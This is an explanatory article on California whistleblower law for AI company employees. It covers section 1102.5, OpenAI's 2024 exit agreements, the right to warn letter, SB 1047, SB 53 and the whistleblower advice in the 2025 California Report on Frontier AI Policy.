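# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy

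## What the law protected before the California report

Whistleblower protection is a legal bar on punishing someone, usually an employee, for disclosing wrongdoing or danger at an organisation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), hereafter the California report, was written by a group of experts and published in June 2025. It advised California to consider broad whistleblower protection for people who work at companies developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including protection for warnings about risky conduct that breaks no law. Some AI company employees had asked for a "right to warn" in an open letter a year earlier. Three months after the report, the state enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on advanced AI that includes whistleblower sections. California law already gave whistleblowers a good deal of protection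 before the report, and that is the baseline for judging what the advice and the new law added.

### From a veto to a statute

The California report grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The AI safety bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety protocols, outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, and it included whistleblower clauses. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. He also named Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to help the state find another approach. Their working group issued a draft on 18 March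 2025 and the final report on 17 June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

The report and the law developed side by side. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, the version of the bill dated 27 March already included protections for AI employees who reported "critical risks". That was nine days after the draft report and almost three months before the final one. Legislators had rewritten much of the bill by September, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described it as an effort to implement the working group's recommendations.

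### What outsiders cannot see

The argument for focusing on AI employees starts from how little outsiders know about AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most of what the public learns about a developer's practices comes from the developer's own deliberate disclosures, whether voluntary or compulsory. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures taken against those risks, and 15% for what happens once a model is in use. A low score shows that a company has published little, but it isn't evidence that the company is hiding a hazard.

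Outside researchers can test a released model, at least where the terms of service allow it. They cannot examine a model still in development, see internal test results, or attend the meeting where managers decide whether those results are good enough. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that, on several of its own biology evaluations, its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI chose to publish this finding in the document that accompanied the release. If it had not, the people able to disclose the finding would have been mainly its own staff.

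The working group drew a parallel with oil companies, which had researched climate change internally and did not fully share their findings with policymakers or the public. Its members added that they did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff argued that most government bodies cannot evaluate AI models well without inside information, so an engineer may recognise a risk that a regulator would miss. The staff gave no cases or figures, but the argument is plausible, and the business groups that later opposed the whistleblower sections did not dispute it. Their disagreement was over whether existing law was already sufficient.

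### The four parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law has to settle who may claim protection, what the disclosure must be about, whom the employee may tell, and what happens to an employer that retaliates. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the new statute by the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI, calls these personal scope, material scope, channels and remedies.

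An employee needs every part of a whistleblower law to work. An employee who reports a covered subject to someone not on the law's list of recipients has no claim, however serious the matter. Even one who meets every condition gains little if the penalty is too small to matter to the employer. Drafters can also broaden one part in exchange for narrowing another, for instance by covering many subjects but allowing reports to only a few confidential recipients.

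California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, applies across industries and long predates the debate about AI. The table lists its rules as they stood in 2024, based on the statutory text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024).

| Part | Rule in section 1102.5 |
|---|---|
| Protected persons | Employees, in private companies as well as public bodies |
| Protected subjects | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation |
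| Permitted recipients | A government or law enforcement agency; a person with authority over the employee; another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation; a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry |
| Remedies | A civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which goes to the employee; lawyers' fees for an employee who wins in court; other remedies available in law, such as damages |

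The section forbids dismissing employees for these disclosures, and it also bars employers from adopting or enforcing policies that prevent them. An employer may not retaliate against someone it suspects of having reported or of being about to report. Nor may it punish an employee for refusing to take part in illegal activity, for a report made in a previous job, or for being related to a whistleblower. Employees are protected even when reporting is part of their job, which would matter to a safety tester at an AI company, whose ordinary work is telling managers what is wrong with a model.

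The Institute for Law & AI reads the section as excluding contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Lawyers' fees were added to the remedies in 2020, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers. Critics expected fee awards to push employees towards litigation and away from settling disputes, but the legislature was not persuaded. California also had a whistleblower telephone line before SB 53. The Attorney General must maintain it, refer calls to the appropriate authority, and keep the identities of the caller and employer confidential during the initial review.

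Section 1102.5 requires an employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, so it protects a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong if the belief was reasonable given what they knew. *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* (Ettinger, 2025) describes a later case in which a worker lost his job after accusing his employer of breaching the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. He had misunderstood the act, which covers only pay gaps due to gender, race or ethnicity. In December 2025 the California Court of Appeal held that such a belief has to be reasonable but need not be legally correct.

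The section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. At an AI company, training methods and unpublished test results may well count as trade secrets, and a worried engineer would need to show them to someone. It is hard to tell from the wording alone how far this exception would let a company act against an employee who took such material to the Attorney General.

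### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer at an AI company runs the last tests on a model before its release. The results suggest that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen and that its safeguards often fail. Managers decide to release it anyway, against the company's safety policy. No statute or regulation forbids the release. The engineer writes to the Attorney General, and the company fires her.

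An employee who accurately reports a danger to a permitted recipient has no claim under section 1102.5 if the danger breaks no law, because the section protects only disclosures of violations. Employment in California is at will by default, so an employer needs no particular reason to dismiss her as long as it avoids an unlawful one. The section would have protected her if she had reported that the company was illegally withholding a colleague's final pay.

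The reasonable-belief standard does not protect her. Oddly, an engineer who reasonably but wrongly thought that a statute barred the release might have a claim, while a better-informed colleague who knew that none did would have no claim.

Section 1102.5 protects employees who report illegal conduct, which unintentionally left a gap for AI. The organisations that sponsored SB 53 (Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) explained the gap in a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis reproduces. In an established industry, a safety hazard will probably breach some rule, so an employee who reports the hazard is also reporting a violation. The sponsors called AI "a nearly unregulated industry", where dangerous behaviour might not be illegal. Little in AI development was illegal in early 2025, so the section gave little protection to employees who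 reported its dangers.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments sent to the working group in April, Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out that the draft of the California report never mentioned section 1102.5. They argued that the omission mattered because the section already covered AI company staff who report violations. A new law giving those staff the same right would probably be redundant unless it added something, such as protection for good-faith warnings of substantial and specific danger to the public. The final report still leaves the section out of its discussion of whistleblowers, and states that protections are generally weaker in the private sector than in the public sector. Someone reading only that passage could easily underestimate the protection that private employees in California already had.

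Business groups overstated what the law covered. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote to legislators that current law already covered whistleblowing about AI safety. Their letter, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, on unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither helps the engineer much. CSU Dominguez Hills' *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a workplace notice, lists unsafe conditions among the protected subjects, but only "with reference to employee safety or health", which does not include a model's danger to people outside the company. The whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley concerns fraud at publicly traded companies.

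The groups had a better argument about clarity. An employee, a manager and a judge can check conduct against the text of a rule, whereas specialists in a research field may sincerely disagree about what is dangerous. For that reason, the groups wrote, existing laws are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal". This is a serious objection to a loosely worded standard of danger. But in making it, the groups also conceded that existing protections don't cover reports of dangerous but lawful conduct, which is the gap the sponsors described.

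### Which companies the new law reaches

SB 53 uses computing power and revenue to define which AI companies it covers, and these definitions also apply to its whistleblower sections. They build on the term "foundation model," which the bill, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines as an AI model with broad training data and general-purpose output that people can adapt to many different tasks.

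- A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
- A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to train one.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
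- A **frontier AI framework** is a developer's documented set of technical and organisational protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that one incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

Bommasani and colleagues use "frontier model" more loosely, for the most capable foundation models of the day, and their examples from March 2025 include DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A fixed threshold of training operations, like the one in SB 53, stays the same until the legislature changes it, and it can miss a capable model trained with less compute. The European Union's AI Act sets its default threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's. To help keep its definitions current, SB 53 requires California's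 Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

It is uncertain how many companies this covers. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large one. Yet when Anthropic supported the bill in September 2025, it described the bill as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". Only insiders know how many operations a developer has used in training, unless the company publishes the figure.

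SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in force for every employee, and the framework requirement affects which reports that section protects. A large frontier developer must publish a framework and comply with it, so a release that breaches the framework now breaks state law as well as company policy. If the engineer in the example worked for such a company, and the safety policy her managers ignored was part of its framework, section 1102.5 would protect her report to the Attorney General. She would have no such claim for the same breach of policy at a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million, which does not have to adopt a framework.

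## What AI employees asked for in 2024

For some AI employees in 2024, the first obstacle to speaking out was a contract, followed by the limits of section 1102.5. OpenAI's exit paperwork put departing employees' equity at risk unless they agreed never to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI's agreements with former staff forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging the agreement was a violation, according to her report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

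OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. Employees who signed received nothing beyond those units, which they had already earned. They had to promise, with no end date, not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

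Another clause barred former staff from disclosing "proprietary information" without written consent from the chief operating officer. Its examples included trade secrets and computer programs, as well as staffing, policies, practices and "philosophies". The release still let them file charges with state and federal agencies and give information in agency investigations. That was little use to someone worried about a danger that didn't involve breaking the law, because there might be no charge to file or investigation to assist.

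Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. According to a profile in TIME, he chose his "freedom to speak up" over the money but remained under confidentiality agreements. He could therefore criticise OpenAI publicly, but only without revealing confidential information he had learned there.

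OpenAI backed down within a week. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. This promise also covered Kokotajlo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it, unless the obligation was mutual. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress. Sayidali and her co-authors credit media coverage for the reversal and say the law had offered Kokotajlo "scant protection".

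Former employees and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about who had known about the provision. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported that Altman and other executives had signed documents containing such terms. According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov told a federal court in April 2025 that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the executives may not have read every clause they signed. But the dispute helps explain why employees wanted commitments that did not depend on trusting management.

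### The right to warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (the right to warn letter), which the California report later cited. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

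Like the working group a year later, the signatories began with how little outsiders knew about AI developers. The companies had only weak obligations to tell governments what they knew about risks, and none to tell the public. The companies also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversaw them, current and former employees were "among the few people" who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies.

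The signatories wrote that whistleblower law did not solve the problem because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". A year later, the sponsors of SB 53 described this gap in section 1102.5.

The letter does not describe any dangerous model or suppressed warning. In a *New York Times* interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo more bluntly accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything a human can. Outsiders could not check that charge from the letter. The signatories' confidentiality obligations may explain the lack of detail, but without more detail their case depends on the companies' incentives and on the exit agreements, which were public by then.

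The signatories asked AI companies, not legislators, for voluntary promises, even though they did not trust those companies to volunteer information. Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles were meant to show the direction that both company policies and laws should take. He wrote that they were not precise enough to be laws, but that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly following them.

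### The four principles

Saunders's commentary specifies what information each principle covers. He defines confidential information as anything about a company that is not public. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are a small part of this, limited to details of how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system is causing harm or could in the future.

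Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. The principle covers only opinions and public information. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid a negative statement even if it is true and reveals nothing private. Saunders gives OpenAI's exit agreements as his example of what companies should not do. He added that OpenAI had still not said whether it might prevent critics from ever selling their equity, so former staff who kept their shares could still have a financial reason to stay quiet.

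The second principle is a "verifiably anonymous" process for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees could use it to disclose any confidential information related to the concern, including trade secrets. In Saunders's model case, a report goes simultaneously to every director, to a regulator if the matter is relevant to it, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power, so no single recipient can suppress it. He contrasts this with a telephone line to one director who can identify the caller. The independent organisation would keep the details confidential but could announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

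The third principle, "a culture of open criticism", would let employees raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protected trade secrets. If managers openly say among themselves that they do not care whether their AI makes fair decisions, Saunders thinks an employee should be able to repeat this outside the company, because it is confidential but reveals nothing about how the technology works. The principle would not protect an employee who publicly complained about her manager. A company would breach the principle if it invited frank posts about its safety work and then quietly reprimanded anyone who wrote a negative one.

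The fourth principle goes furthest. It would protect employees who publicly share confidential information about a risk, potentially including trade secrets, "after other processes have failed". The signatories set an order for this:

- If an adequate anonymous process exists, the employee uses it first.
- If that process fails, the employee may go to the public, without releasing confidential information unnecessarily.
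- If no adequate process exists, the employee may go to the public at once.

Saunders illustrates the second case with a company whose policy gives it 30 days to say how it will address a concern. An employee named Eve waits 30 days, hears nothing, and talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. She would be protected, but not if she had ignored the process and posted a rant containing intellectual property.

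The order gives companies a reason to build a good process, since without one their staff may go straight to the press. But in the example, the company never answers. If it had replied on day 29 that it had studied Eve's concern and disagreed, it would be unclear whether the process had failed, or who should decide. Saunders would protect employees who publicly claim that a process has failed, which leaves the first judgement to them. This works as a statement of principle, but a court would need a test for whether a process has failed.

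### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. In response to the letter, OpenAI warned that disclosures could reach "bad actors" who might misuse its technology, and could harm the United States' lead in AI, according to Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024). The concern about misuse applies especially to information a whistleblower is likely to have. A test report showing exactly how a model's safeguards fail would help a regulator judge the danger, but it would also help someone trying to bypass those safeguards.

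The signatories accepted much of this, excluding trade secrets from the third principle and putting a confidential process ahead of publicity in the fourth. The remaining dispute was mostly over how much a company may call secret. Saunders limits trade secrets to information that would help a competitor copy a system. OpenAI's 2024 release also treated practices and philosophies as proprietary, so it could have covered the managers' remarks about fairness. OpenAI (2026) later distinguished between "raising concerns and revealing company trade secrets", which is closer to the letter's position, at least in wording.

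In reply, OpenAI also pointed to existing ways for staff to raise concerns through an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, while Google DeepMind did not immediately respond, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported that the committee consisted of Altman, three board members and five engineering executives, which means six of its nine members helped run the company. OpenAI later said that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some issues may go to the board's audit committee.

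Neither channel met the second principle, because neither sent reports to a regulator or an independent organisation. OpenAI has since moved closer to the letter's position. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI invites good-faith concerns about AI safety as well as reports of misconduct, and says employees may also report to government agencies, including the California Attorney General's office. However, a company can revise its own policy, and the employees had good reason to want something firmer.

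### What SB 1047 would have protected

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of SB 1047 for a hearing on 18 June, opens with three paragraphs from the letter. At that point the bill protected only employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. Wiener agreed to keep working on the whistleblower clauses and expand them.

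The version that passed at the end of August was much broader. The table lists its rules, based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). They applied to developers of "covered models" and to those developers' contractors. Covered models were at first mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million.

| Part | Rule in SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Protected persons | Employees and corporate officers; contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers involved in assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm |
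| Protected subjects | A breach of the bill's safety requirements; an unreasonable risk that an AI model will cause or materially enable critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law" |
| Permitted recipients | The Attorney General; the Labor Commissioner. A separate internal process would take anonymous reports to the developer |
| Remedies | A temporary or preliminary court order for the employee; the civil penalty in section 1102.5, for conduct that would violate the Labor Code |

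Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered some harms from a model acting with little human oversight, and other harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 would have closed the gap that the signatories had complained about. The engineer whose company released a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen could have gone to the Attorney General if she reasonably believed that the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. She could have reported the release as a violation, because the bill prohibited releasing a covered model that posed such a risk. The bill would also have protected her for reporting the risk itself, even if the release was legal. This second ground extended to models too small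 to count as covered, provided that their developer had also trained a covered one.

It did not cover every risk in the letter, which also mentioned inequality, manipulation and misinformation. An employee worried about those would have needed to show a link to critical harm, or a breach of another law that section 1102.5 already covered.

SB 1047 would have protected outside advisers only if they worked on critical harm, and it did not mention former employees, who made up most of the letter's signatories. The San Francisco Public Press later wrote that the bill would have protected "virtually all workers who come in contact with AI development", which is nearly right only for current staff.

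The bill's contract provisions only partly met the first principle. They would have barred a developer from using employment terms to stop someone from taking a protected concern to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even if no investigation was under way. This protection would have been clearer than the exception in OpenAI's release. But the bill did not ban non-disparagement agreements, so a company could still have asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it in public.

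The internal process came closer to the second principle. Developers would have had to accept anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors not implicated in them. Contractors' employees could also have used the process, which covered violations of law, misleading statements about the company's safety protocol, and failures to disclose known risks to employees. But no independent organisation would have received the reports, and employees who wanted a regulator to know would have had to report to it separately.

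SB 1047's maximum penalty for retaliation, borrowed from section 1102.5, was $10,000, which was small for companies of this size. By contrast, a first safety violation that caused harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. The employee would not have received the retaliation penalty, because money that the Attorney General collected under the bill would have gone to a state enforcement fund.

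The bill, which Newsom vetoed, gave employees no right to warn the public, even after every other process had failed. The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint or a summary of it if they concluded that this would serve the public interest. They would first have had to remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger public safety. These limits addressed the companies' worry about uncontrolled leaks, but the bill would not have protected an employee who took a complaint to a reporter after officials ignored it.

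## What the California report recommends

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left California without a right to warn, and his working group took up the subject. Its advice on whistleblowers takes up about one page of the California report and one of the eight key principles at the front. Bommasani and colleagues begin that page with the right to warn letter, then go through the choices someone drafting a law would face, but settle few of them.

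### How strong the advice is

The working group wrote that its report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation". The report offers principles that state officials "could consider" when they write laws. The sixth principle describes whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". It is clear about the purpose of whistleblower protections but doesn't specify how strong they should be.

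The three instruments belong to an approach the working group calls "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so they should publish more of what they know, and others should be able to check it. Suppose a developer announces that it tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks before releasing it. An outside evaluator may test the released model and find it dangerous but cannot tell whether the earlier tests took place, whereas an employee who worked on the release can. The working group expects employees to make such disclosures only "under exceptional circumstances", so it treats whistleblowers as a backstop to the other two instruments.

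The report offers little evidence for this. Its statement that whistleblowers "can play a critical role in surfacing misconduct" is quoted from a 2025 work by Henry Wu, but Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), a summary by lawyers at Covington, presents it as a finding of the report. Apart from the right to warn letter, the whistleblower section describes no case of an AI employee speaking out and has no data on whether legal protection leads more people to do so.

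Some press coverage made the advice sound stronger than it was. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Panel Calls for More Disclosure From Developers* (2025) reported that the panel was "urging" lawmakers to grant employees whistleblower protections. In the whistleblower section, the working group says only that policymakers "may consider" broader protections. CalMatters had summarised the March draft more accurately as a suggestion to "consider enacting rules". Kokotajlo told CalMatters that the draft seemed like progress but that he wanted more specific proposals. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, thought the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see. He wanted the final version to include recommendations that legislators could act on, but it included none on whistleblowers.

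The report's advice is cautious, but it seems to have influenced legislation. Wiener said in March that his office was considering which of the recommendations to put into SB 53. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) quotes a sentence from the enacted law that repeats the sixth principle almost word for word but omits its reference to third-party evaluations. That principle is broad enough to be compatible with almost any whistleblower law.

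### Eligible people

Bommasani and colleagues base their list of questions on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects many federal employees. They first ask who is eligible. They write that most existing laws cover all of an organisation's employees, particularly in the private sector. The exceptions they give are in the federal government, where separate laws protect military personnel and intelligence agency staff.

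The working group treats whistleblower protection for all employees as the norm. It considers the "central question" for AI to be whether to protect other people as well, such as contractors. Broader coverage may make companies more accountable, but it also costs more, because developers "may need to implement additional reporting channels and legal frameworks". The working group does not say whether the added accountability would justify the cost.

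*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a San Francisco Public Press article, wrongly reports that the panel advised the state to protect contractors and third parties along with every employee because this would bring "stronger accountability benefits". The quoted phrase comes from the California report, but the same sentence goes on to mention the greater cost. The article repeats the mistake in a table, which lists the panel's recommendation as covering "any employees or contractors" who report "any safety risk". Inside Global Tech correctly described the contractor passage as noting tradeoffs.

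The mistake affects the assessment of SB 53 because the article later claims that the law offers less protection than the working group recommended "on every measure". A law can leave out contractors and still be compatible with the group's advice, and while excluding most employees departs from what the group described as normal practice, it does not depart from anything the group expressly recommended.

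The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which surveys AI company insiders about their options for raising concerns, rejects the cost argument in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. It argues that most of the companies concerned already comply with European Union rules that protect suppliers, unpaid advisers and many others. Meta and OpenAI already have public reporting channels, which they could extend to the United States.

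The cost also depends on what the law requires. Requiring every developer to build an internal reporting system for its contractors' staff would cost developers money, but forbidding them to punish a contractor for writing to the Attorney General would require no new channel. The working group's argument is therefore stronger against requiring internal channels for contractors than against protecting contractors from retaliation.

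### Eligible warnings

According to Bommasani and colleagues, whistleblower protections usually require that a disclosure concern an appropriate topic and that the employee follow an established reporting procedure. On appropriate topics, they rely on a 2025 survey by Michelle Nie, which found that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of law.

The report then gives an example of where this focus on violations of law fails: a company releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The engineer whose managers released a risky model against company policy is in this position, because she has no violation of law to report. The working group concludes that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities".

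The report's most important advice on whistleblowers is to broaden their protections, which addresses the gap that the letter's signatories and the sponsors of SB 53 had both described. But the report does not specify how much broader the protections should be. A drafter would still have to decide how serious and how likely a danger must be to qualify, and whether to include unfair hiring decisions made by a model as well as a model's help in building a weapon.

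The working group's only further guidance is that the protections may draw on "notions of 'good faith' reporting" in fields such as cybersecurity. The work it cites, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a safe harbour for people outside a company who test its AI systems. The working group explains in its section on third-party evaluation that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban from the platform or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for legal protection like that given to cybersecurity testers. In return, cybersecurity testers are expected to behave responsibly, for instance by telling the people who can fix a flaw before publishing the details.

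The comparison with cybersecurity is useful because a security flaw is not normally a crime, so people who report one are not expected to name a law it breaks. An employee worried about a dangerous model could be treated the same way. But while an outside tester mainly risks losing access or being sued, an employee also risks losing their job and has usually agreed to keep the company's information confidential.

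A good-faith standard also poses a problem for drafters because it concerns the whistleblower's honesty rather than the size of the danger. An engineer might sincerely believe that a model is dangerous because she misread a test. Under Section 1102.5, her belief would have to be reasonable, but the working group does not say whether honesty should be enough.

### Reporting procedures and existing law

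The second condition concerns the reporting procedure. Bommasani and colleagues give two examples of who might receive a disclosure, a company's board or "a designated entity in the government". They note that established channels can make reporting secure and potentially anonymous, and they mention the right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority under the European Union's AI Act. They argue that a clear procedure can make companies more accountable while protecting trade secrets and information that someone could misuse. They do not discuss disclosures to the press or the public, which the right to warn letter proposed protecting as a last resort.

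The California report's wider discussion of transparency helps explain its interest in official channels. It says that a company can disclose sensitive commercial information to the government "at little risk" if the government has good information security. According to the report, AI companies have also not reached the "Pareto frontier", the point at which improving one thing means giving up some of another, so more transparency may not require sacrificing other values. If so, regulators could learn more from employees without much loss to trade secrets, but this depends on a secure channel staffed by people who understand what employees report.

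The working group's last question is how far existing law applies. In 2023, Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to evaluate their regulatory and enforcement powers, and the working group suggests that existing authority could also be considered for AI whistleblowing. Public-sector protections, it adds, may sometimes cover a private company's employees when the government buys AI from that company. An engineer whose model is sold to a public agency might therefore have protection that a colleague working on a consumer product lacks. But the working group does not say which laws have this effect or what they require.

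The report does not mention section 1102.5, California's main whistleblower statute and the law most likely to protect both engineers. In March, Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association had praised the working group to CalMatters for its care in surveying existing laws, which she said would help avoid duplication.

### What footnote 6 leaves out

The working group discusses three of the four parts of a whistleblower law: who is protected, which subjects count and who may receive a report. It covers the fourth, remedies, only in footnote 6, where Bommasani and colleagues write that they "deliberately avoid exploring the enforcement mechanisms". They also set aside how whistleblower protections interact with contracts such as non-disclosure agreements. They call these subjects "essential considerations in designing whistleblower policy" but give no reason in the footnote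 for leaving them out.

Contracts were central to the dispute that produced the right to warn letter. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and the first of the letter's four principles would have ended such agreements. The California report cites the letter but does not address whether employees should be able to sign away the right to criticise a company. It also does not address how large a penalty would have to be to deter a company worth billions of dollars.

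### Changes between March and June

The working group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments until 8 April. It received more than 60 submissions. Bullock and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in their own names, sent theirs on the last day. They welcomed the section on whistleblowers and asked for three changes, none of which appears in the June text.

| Request in April 2025 | Final report, June 2025 |
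|---|---|
| Remove the wording about breaches of company policy, or make clear that a breach is not a condition of protection; refer to a common legal standard of danger | Keeps the wording about company policy; names no standard of danger |
| Describe section 1102.5 | Does not mention it |
| Recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for acting on them | Mentions a designated government body as a possible recipient; recommends no hotline or office |

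The first request concerned the example of a company that ignores its safety policy. Bullock and Arnold thought the draft seemed to limit protection to cases where risky conduct also breached a company policy, which would be "a highly unusual limitation". They warned that such a limit would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

For example, suppose two companies release equally dangerous models. The first had promised in writing never to release a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the second had promised nothing. If the law protected only reports of policy breaches, it would protect an engineer at the first company who warned the state, but not one at the second. The first company could also remove that protection by deleting its promise.

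The final report still refers to actions that "may clearly pose a risk and violate company policies". The policy breach is probably only an illustration, because the recommendation that follows covers "a broader range of activities" and does not mention policies, but the working group could have removed the doubt by deleting a few words.

As one possible approach, Bullock and Arnold had suggested replacement wording that would protect anyone who "reasonably believes" that a disclosure relates to a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This wording comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal law on which the working group based its list of questions. The working group therefore had a model for protecting warnings about dangers that don't involve breaking the law, but did not pass it on to legislators.

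SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their published frameworks, so the working group's example of dangerous but lawful conduct now applies mainly to smaller frontier developers.

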